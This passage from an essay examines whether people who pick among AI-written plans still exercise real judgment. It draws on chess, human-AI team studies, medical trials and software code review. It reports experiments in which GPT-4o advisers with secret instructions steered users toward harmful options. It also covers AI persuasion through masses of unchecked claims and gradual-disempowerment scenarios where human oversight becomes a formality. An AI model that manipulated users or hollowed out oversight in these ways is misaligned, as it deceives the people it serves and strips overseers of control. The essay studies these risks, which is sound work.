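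Edwards's older games show that human judgment used to add something. In one of them, engines recommended castling and staying a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that this led to an ending in which his opponent could block any progress, so he moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win. He could choose better than the stronger engines because he knew one of their weaknesses. Neural networks have since removed many such weaknesses from engines. Edwards thinks humans' main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns.

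He tried this in the 32nd final and took 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn to the square he wanted. He believed he could force the next advance too, but not within 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The game was drawn. His plan may have been better than anything an engine would have suggested, but we can't tell from the result.

So equal options probably explain most of the draws, but we can't tell from them whether a good human chooser still improves on an engine. An experiment could test this by having correspondence players start from unbalanced positions, where mistakes are more likely to change the result. Half would choose freely, and the other half would have to play their engine's first suggestion. If the free choosers scored better, their judgment would still be adding something.

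Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, is running a tournament that changes the scoring instead. He says that about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are draws, so his event's 78 games would normally produce only one or two wins. Under a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, a win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, a side that finishes ahead in material gets three points and the other gets one, but if material is equal, each gets two. Play began in November 2025, and such tournaments can take years. If some players regularly earn more from draws than others with similar engines, that will suggest their choices matter. One reader objected that having more pieces doesn't always mean having the better position and that players would avoid sacrifices. The results may therefore apply more to a slightly different game than to ordinary chess.

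### Small choices and rare blunders

Correspondence chess players don't need brilliant moves as long as they avoid bad ones, but success in other tasks depends on doing slightly better many times. A commenter who suggested simpler versions of Deception Chess used this distinction to ask how much someone can learn about an adviser from a single move.

Chess ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to 3500 for the best engines, and a 300-point lead separates two players fairly reliably, so chess has roughly ten levels of skill. Suppose a game were the sum of 30 equally important moves. Over the whole game, the stronger side's small advantage on each move would grow 30 times, but luck would partly cancel out and grow only √30, or about 5.5, times. The ten levels would therefore shrink to fewer than two on a single move. A player with a 300-point lead scores about 85 per cent of the available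 points on average. If luck follows a bell curve, that player's suggestion for a single move would be the better one only about 57 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge of moves would learn little about two advisers from one suggestion each.

If rare blunders decide the game, most moves don't help tell the two advisers apart, because both suggest something safe. But on a decisive move, the difference between them can be almost as clear as the result of a whole game. The commenter thought real chess was closer to this.

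The same person also proposed a test that one player could run at home. The player would first establish a rating with help from an engine about as strong as she is, then with a series of stronger ones. She would then get advice from two engines of different strengths without knowing which was which. In one version she would see only their recommended moves and scores. In another she could also see the continuations they calculated, and in a third she could use the engines however she liked, including playing them against each other. If she could tell good advice from bad, she would do nearly as well as with the stronger engine alone.

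If she could only guess which engine to follow, she would perform about halfway between the two on tasks where small advantages add up, but much worse on tasks where a single blunder can decide the result. Suppose the weaker engine suggests a losing move four times in a game, and playing any one of them would lose the game. She would avoid all four in only one game out of 16.

The test could also show whether people can distinguish engines rated 1800 and 2100 more easily than engines rated 2700 and 3300, and whether they side with the weaker adviser because its reasoning is more like their own. The test involves no deception, so its results would be a baseline for measuring how much harm deception adds. The commenter had no plans to run it and doubted that the answer would change anyone's mind about larger questions.

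Small choices add up when a manager sets a hospital's staffing each week. If she could score every suggestion from two advisers afterwards, and one adviser's was better 57 per cent of the time, she would need about 77 weeks for a 95 per cent chance that the better adviser was ahead. That is slow, but her mistakes in the meantime would be small.

A bank rescue is more like a game that one blunder can lose. Most clauses in the minister's three plans are probably harmless, but the one that ties up the savers' fund could undo the rest. Her average skill at judging clauses matters less than whether she looks closely at that one. She would do well to ask each adviser which part of a rival plan could do the most damage, and to spend most of her day on that part. A dishonest adviser can give good advice on everything else, as Aphyer did, and save its deception for the one decision that matters.

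### Where a chess board is a poor guide

The rules of chess make advice easier to check than it would be in government. Another commenter pointed out that, with enough time, the advisers could play out the game from each suggested move, and the player could choose the move that won. A dishonest adviser could win such a contest only by finding good moves. Zane didn't allow this, because people can't test a plan for safe AI somewhere else before using it on Earth. The minister can't try out three rescues either, and no simulator can reproduce a banking crisis as exactly as a chess program can reproduce a game of chess.

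Chess also doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as success, which the first camp considers the minister's main contribution. Alex and Max both wanted to win, and the rules define winning. A beginner's failure to choose between chess moves is therefore evidence about a person's ability to tell whether a plan will work, but not about the ability to decide who should pay for it.

The argument over Rutar's scoring is about as close as chess comes to a question of values. An engine could be adapted to find the best moves under either system, but the players would still have to decide which kind of chess they want.

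## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Outside chess, researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people make the final decision after getting advice from an AI system. The most useful ones measure how well the person does alone, the system does alone, and the person does with the system's help. The person's judgment has added something to the advice if the two together do better than either alone. If they do worse than the system alone, the person would have done better to accept all of its advice.

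### When the adviser is the better partner

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

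This average combines two opposite results. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both patterns. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When people identified birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and the AI scored 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI also know better when to trust it. Like the people judging hotel reviews, the minister is less capable than the AI advising her, and the gap between them is wider.

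Results also depended on the type of task. When pairs chose from a fixed set of options, as the minister does, they did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they wrote or drew something, they did 0.19 better, though this could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI, and the agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better partner. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the first camp's proposal that the adviser should supply the facts and the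 chooser the priorities, although the studies differed in many other ways. (The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage and used a second AI agent to check more.)

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 results, argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with AI. People might get better at using advice if they found out how their decisions turned out, but this would help only with decisions they make often.

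### Doctors who keep the final say

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on current models, because doctors routinely make the final decision and researchers can score it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

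Later trials found more benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference materials, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 101 American doctors with GPT-5.4, a much newer model. The cases came from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six patients, two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some didn't use the AI at all, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it.

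The doctors often left out good steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's. So the doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed, even though it was stronger overall. The minister can't improve her choice by combining options, because she can only sell the bank, nationalise it or close it.

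Wu and colleagues also found that the AI systems' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. A person choosing among plans will find omissions especially hard to notice, because a plan with a missing step can look complete.

The study closest to choosing from a menu is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering, each doctor saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, although it ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best model now available.

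| Task | Person alone | Pair | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Questions on skin conditions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

### When an override helps

A simple calculation shows why a person with the final say can make a good adviser worse. Suppose an AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. The person overrides 10 per cent of its answers at random and replaces each with one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Their joint accuracy is

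0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5 per cent.

Her overrides help only if her replacements are right more often than the answers they replace. Her replacements are right 60 per cent of the time, so more than 40 per cent of the answers she overrides would have to be wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the system's answers overall. If she overrides 100 out of 1,000 answers, she has to catch more than 40 of the system's 50 mistakes and override fewer than 60 of its 950 right answers.

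The more accurate the system is, the less she can afford to override:

| AI alone | With 10% random overrides | Most she can override without a loss, if she catches every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 50% of answers |
| 90% | 87% | 25% |
| 95% | 91.5% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 2.5% |

The example assumes that a question can have several acceptable answers, as it often can when doctors plan a treatment. If only one answer is right, overriding it is always a mistake, and random overrides would reduce accuracy from 95 to at most 86 per cent.

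Each of Chanda and colleagues' questions had one right answer. In 219 cases, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. After seeing the AI's answer, the doctors went against it in 92 of these cases and were right in 31, about a third. To improve on the AI, they needed to be right in more than half of the 92.

Some mistakes in a bank rescue are worse than others, but counting right answers treats them all as equally bad. Suppose one of the system's 50 mistakes is a disaster that does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes. The random overrides in the first example add about 35 ordinary mistakes per 1,000 answers. If the person also had more than about a 35 per cent chance of stopping the disaster, her power to override would be worth keeping even though it lowered her average accuracy. This is a good argument for letting the minister refuse a plan, provided she is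 better at recognising disasters than ordinary mistakes.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

People with the final say can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Accepting a machine's bad advice because they trust it without checking it enough is called *automation bias*. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study made both errors at almost the same rate. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases. Rejecting good advice lost them more than three times as many right answers as accepting bad advice did, because the AI was right much more often than they were.

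A remedy for people rejecting right advice can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. When doctors thought that at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, they adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answers only 35 per cent of the time if they saw support, compared with 92 per cent if they saw none. This is a correlation, since the doctors rated the sources themselves, and only 48 cases tested their resistance to wrong advice. Still, it is a reason for a minister to be wary of trusting a plan because its author can quote a supporting clause. In a debate, the other side can at least quote the context that the author left out.

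Automation bias can be severe when an adviser has earned trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a good product would make, so these figures don't predict what happens in hospitals.

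Records from real clinics show both failures on a smaller scale. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Reviewers found an actively harmful AI recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, the AI's advice led clinicians to remove every risk the reviewers had found in their first notes. The advice nearly always followed local guidelines, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of visits. Some of those notes may have needed no changes.

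Oversight sometimes works well. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found that 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses contained significant fabrications. They usually caught these, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI's help. Many of the invented details were easy to check, such as a finding that didn't appear in the patient's scan report.

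Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied AI assessments. A computer program couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had received AI reports from notes by those who hadn't. This is some evidence against blind acceptance in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with an incorrect report.

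People's own accounts of who decides are weak evidence. Most of the German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said they always made the decision themselves. One said, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." But three of them recalled cases in which an AI system had come close to swaying them. Leaders who say they use AI only for a second opinion may be just as sincere, but finding out how much the advice affects them would require comparing their decisions with and without it.

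### Advisers with a hidden aim

As far as anyone knows, the medical systems were designed to help. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI adviser isn't designed to help the user. Its 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend, each with four options in random order, one good and three harmful. They rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

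A third of the advisers, roughly, had instructions to help. The others had a secret instruction to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and some of these also received a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one:

| Decision | Adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
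| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8 per cent for harmful switches with the neutral adviser. The gap is large either way.)

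The tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, so a hidden aim was enough for an adviser to do harm. Most people also found the manipulative advisers helpful. With purchases, 13 per cent of people whose adviser had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of it without being asked, compared with 29 per cent of those whose adviser also had the tactics. With emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent did in either group. The situations were imaginary and nobody lost money, so people may have been less careful than with a real purchase. But the options were also simple enough for anyone to understand, unlike the minister's three plans.

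### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

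The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. After about eight more hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

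The AI's persuasive lead over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its replies normally averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which partners were making false claims. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, these persuaders did not have to report true findings.

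In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring for the minister, who signs on the same day, before the effect can fade, than for a voter whose election is a year away.

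Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a warning helps. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, but such a label identifies only the author, not the author's goal. A limit on length has better support. It removed the AI's advantage here, and in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment it kept the critic from winning with ever longer objections. The minister could limit each plan's author to one page of argument, with the contracts attached for another system to check.

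### Order, format and the number of options

An adviser that writes the options also chooses their order and descriptions. Experiments on shopping suggest that the descriptions matter more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose products, some of them sponsored. With an ordinary search page that favoured sponsored products, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. The share was 26.8 per cent when a chatbot only listed these products first, and 61.2 per cent when it argued for them.

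The order of options also had little effect on people in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). It changed their product choices by 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while a short persuasive message changed them by 9.9 points. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that people favour the top of ranked lists such as search results. They may skim long lists but read short ones properly, in which case the order of three rescue plans shouldn't matter much.

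A list of options can make people trust an adviser too much. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with AI advice in the form of a single diagnosis with an explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. When the AI's first choice was wrong, doctors with the list followed it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for doctors with the other formats. Perhaps a list makes an adviser seem to have considered everything. A menu of three plans might then make the minister less critical of the recommended plan than if she had received it alone.

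Several options can also make people feel more in control without changing how they choose. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) showed people alternative analyses written by an AI agent. Seven participants became less certain, which is sensible when analyses disagree. Five anchored on the middle result, which is where Kissinger said departments put the option they wanted. Four looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. Some said that seeing alternatives gave them more agency, but participants rarely thought of other approaches themselves, and they found that the extra information took more effort to process.

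An AI adviser could build on the chooser's own reasoning instead of recommending what to do. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people made investment decisions with one assistant that recommended changes and another that built on reasons they had written down. Eleven preferred the assistant that recommended changes, and ten preferred the other. The recommendations gave people ideas they wouldn't have had, but people felt more in control when the assistant built on their own reasons.

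### Testing choices that depend on values

Most of these experiments, like the chess games, need a right answer, so they measure how well people judge facts and provide little evidence about choices that depend on values. Even for the emotional problems in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided which response was best.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and found that a conversation of about 15 minutes moved people's views on policy by about 13 points. This suggests that an adviser could also change the priorities the first camp relies on.

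A direct test would measure facts and values separately. Researchers could build a simulated town whose budget affects rents, clinics and taxes in ways hidden from participants. Participants would first state how much they care about each result. An AI system with access to the simulator would then write three plans, and each participant would pick one without trying it out. The researchers could run all three plans to find which was best by that participant's priorities. They could then compare the participant's pick with the AI's recommendation and with a random draw.

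Researchers should also show the same menu to people with opposite priorities. If those who care most about rents and those who care most about taxes both pick the recommended plan, their values have not affected the choice, even if the plan turns out well. If each group picks the plan that serves it best, people are still using judgment when they choose. The researchers would have to ask participants about their priorities again afterwards to see whether the adviser had changed them.

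Some participants would get a system designed to help them, and others one with a hidden bias towards higher spending. Half of each group would also get a critic. The menus could include flawed plans, much as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving their writing, four of them flawed. Researchers could then count how often people accept bad plans and reject good ones. With two plans on each menu, they would need about 200 independent choices for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing someone who picks the better plan 60 per cent of the time from someone who is guessing.

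Researchers could vary the capability gap by giving some participants a week to study the town and others ten minutes, and by using stronger and weaker AI systems, though no simulator that people can build will contain an adviser beyond all human understanding. The first camp would have good evidence for its view if people's choices kept reflecting their priorities as the gap grew, and the second camp would if the choices became no better than a random draw. The third camp would need to show that a critic stops choices from getting worse as the gap grows, including when the adviser has a hidden aim.

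## Whether the power to refuse survives speed, competition and routine

In the experiments, people who rejected an AI system's advice lost at most a little accuracy. Outside the laboratory, rejecting advice also takes time, and it can put the chooser behind rivals who accept their AI's advice. She may therefore keep her legal right to refuse but use it less each year, until she can no longer use it well. This worry applies even to a minister who can judge plans well today.

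### How a right to refuse wears away

Suppose the finance ministry starts by using its AI system for routine work. The system proposes what to do about small banks that have broken a rule, and an official studies each proposal for half a day before approving or refusing it. If she refuses, her staff need several more days to write an alternative, which is usually somewhat worse. As the system improves, their alternatives fall further short of its proposals.

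Meanwhile, ministries abroad approve such proposals within an hour, and the banks at home complain about delays. So the official cuts her review to an hour and later to ten minutes, which seems sensible because she rarely finds anything. Companies face this pressure more directly. If careful checking makes a firm shrink by 3 per cent a year relative to a rival that skips it, and the two start at the same size, the firm will be about a quarter smaller than its rival after ten years.

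Then the people who could write an alternative leave or get out of practice. If the ministry has 40 people who can model a bank's losses, and it replaces none of the 10 per cent who leave each year, 14 remain after ten years. With fewer skilled staff, the ministry takes longer to write an alternative and the result is worse, so each refusal is harder to justify than the last.

People can hand control to an AI through a series of steps, none of which looks like giving up control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of a company that spends a year writing detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants from an AI system. The results are good, so the company realises it could save effort by just asking for a new campaign based on past successes.

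In the same year, Ajeya Cotra, who told the story of the eight-year-old heir, used the term *obsolescence regime* for where this could lead. In such a world, companies, armies and governments have to let AI systems do most of their work and make most of their decisions to stay competitive. They can still legally refuse, but they lose to their rivals if they refuse often enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. They also expect skills to decline early, since companies and workers have less reason to invest in an ability once they think AI will soon replace it. The ministry might stop training bank analysts several years before its system can replace them.

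A minister is partly protected from competition, because no rival can take over her ministry if she is slow. But refusing the system's advice is still riskier for her career than following it. If she overrules a system that has been right 50 times and savers lose money, she will have to explain why. If she follows it and they lose money, she can say that any minister would have done the same, though she may still take some of the blame, like the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

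### Out of human hands, or out of human control

People who discuss these scenarios sometimes distinguish a future out of human hands from one out of human control. In the first, AI systems advise on nearly everything and catch most serious mistakes, so human competence matters much less. In the second, people can no longer meaningfully choose what happens. A passenger asleep in a taxi is leaving the driving to someone else, but she can wake up and ask to go somewhere different. If the doors are locked and the driver ignores her, she has also lost control.

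Many people would accept the first future for bank rescues, as they accept it for most of a flight. The erosion argument is that the first future tends to turn into the second. The minister can take back a decision only if somebody notices that she should and somebody can do the work in the system's place, and both become less likely the longer the system runs things.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a government where this has partly happened. Politicians "ostensibly make the decisions", but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but they rely on more AI to understand what they oversee.

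A minister's veto can weaken even if no AI system wants power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue, which has less need to listen to its citizens. The same applies inside a ministry. Frederick the Great's officials could ignore his decrees because he had nobody else to carry them out. This made them hard to control, but it also meant that a ruler with a terrible plan needed many people to go along with it. If an AI system both writes and carries out the rescue plan, officials can no longer stop it by refusing to cooperate, so more depends on the minister's veto even as that veto weakens.

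### Whether people would let it happen

One objection is that people will notice and push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if technology developed by its own logic and people merely adjusted. He thinks conflict and organised resistance would change the course of events, possibly well before AI is capable enough to take over much of the work. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

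The objection has some force. Sweden's prime minister was only asking ChatGPT for second opinions, and Swedes still complained that nobody had voted for it. Governments can also remove the competitive penalty for caution by requiring it of every firm. A firm that must check every AI proposal loses nothing to rivals that must do the same, at least until it faces foreign competitors that don't have to.

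But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people will spend money to influence politics and public opinion, which will weaken the institutions that might have resisted. This is a reason to doubt that resistance would succeed, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, and they don't estimate how strong the companies' influence or the resistance would be.

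The mechanisms Jedlička describes can also work against refusal. He argues that people act on what they believe about a situation, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will. If depositors think that only the AI system's plan is safe, a minister who rejects it on Sunday may cause the panic the system predicted. If the public distrusts such systems, approving the plan could cause the panic instead. His criticism therefore shows that the future is hard to predict more than it shows that the minister can safely refuse. Neither paper measures whether people's ability to review AI work is declining, which is easier to study in software.

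### A company whose output doubled

Programmers at most software companies submit code changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague is supposed to review before the company merges them into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the company's 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

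The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. If each reviewer had spent the same hours on review as before, the average change would have received a little less than half as much review time.

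| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Even so, the quality of the code did not visibly suffer. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although according to a footnote it gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely than usual to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, once the researchers adjusted for busy developers submitting more of everything.

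One reading is that review stayed sound, with AI reviewers catching routine errors and people saving their comments for changes that needed them. The percentages and the growth in volume imply that people left written comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9 per cent more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments than usual on the pull requests of four of the five AI agents it examined, although the agents' work was merged faster on average than people's.

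The other reading is that review became shallow and the harm has not yet shown up. A company undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people who look less closely notice fewer. The measures also miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also found that the company kept up by letting work bypass careful human review. Among pull requests that did get a reviewer's comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

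The numbers are consistent with both readings, and come from one company that was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found a smaller change. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. But among contributors classed as "fleet operators" of AI agents, the rate of human review fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout.

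So the third step of the erosion, briefer review, has already happened in at least one company that pushed for speed. The study provides less evidence for the fourth step. It didn't test whether the reviewers had become worse at reviewing, and the company could presumably slow down again.

### How the law tells a decision from a formality

Courts and legislators have had to settle when a person who approves a computer's output has really decided something. The rules below mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs, so they probably wouldn't apply to a bank rescue, but they are still useful as tests.

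EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

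The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant would get no explanation. Parliament could be in the same position after a bank rescue. The company that built the system would say the minister chose, and the minister would not be able to explain the forecasts.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar idea. Under its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, gives more detail in its AI guidance, first written before the Act. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against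 a recommendation, and they must weigh it alongside other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, to ensure that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, and can interpret, override or ignore its output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices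 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Taken together, the rules suggest four things to ask about a chooser. The minister's bank rescue and her officials' routine work on small banks come out differently:

| Question | Bank rescue on Sunday | Routine cases at small banks |
|---|---|---|
| May she depart from the advice? | Yes, but refusing every plan means insolvency on Monday | Yes, at the cost of some delay |
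| Is she competent to? | On who should bear the losses, but not on the forecasts | Yes, while the ministry keeps its analysts |
| Does she have time? | One day for several hundred pages | Half a day at first, ten minutes later |
| Does she ever do it? | Too few cases to say | Officials can count |

She has the formal right in both cases. Under the Court of Justice's test, much depends on why she signs. If she takes whichever plan the system recommends, she draws strongly on the recommendation and the system has in effect decided. If she rejects it because she puts savers first, she has made at least that decision herself. The test was designed for a score, however, and gives little guidance about a plan the system never offered.

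### When nobody is competent to evaluate

If an AI is so capable that no human can judge its plans, whether a person's choice among them counts as automated depends on what makes a reviewer competent. If the reviewer must be able to assess each plan on its merits, nobody qualifies, and every such choice counts as automated, whoever signs it. The legal remedy then becomes rather circular, because both the EU and the UK give people affected by an automated decision the right to ask for a human to intervene, and that human couldn't evaluate the plan either.

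Article 14 requires something more achievable, that officials understand the system's abilities and limits, which they could learn from years of testing. They might find that its forecasts of withdrawals are reliable but its forecasts of panics are not, and refuse any plan that depends on predicting a panic. But as the gap between their abilities and the system's widens, they may not recognise which plans depend on such a prediction.

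Counting refusals would not by itself show whether an official is exercising judgment. An official who refused a tenth of proposals at random would also have a healthy-looking refusal rate.

### What a low refusal rate shows

A chooser who almost never refuses may have an excellent adviser or an empty veto, and the rate alone can't separate the two. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones she refuses and *f* the share of good ones she refuses by mistake. Then

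refusal rate = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

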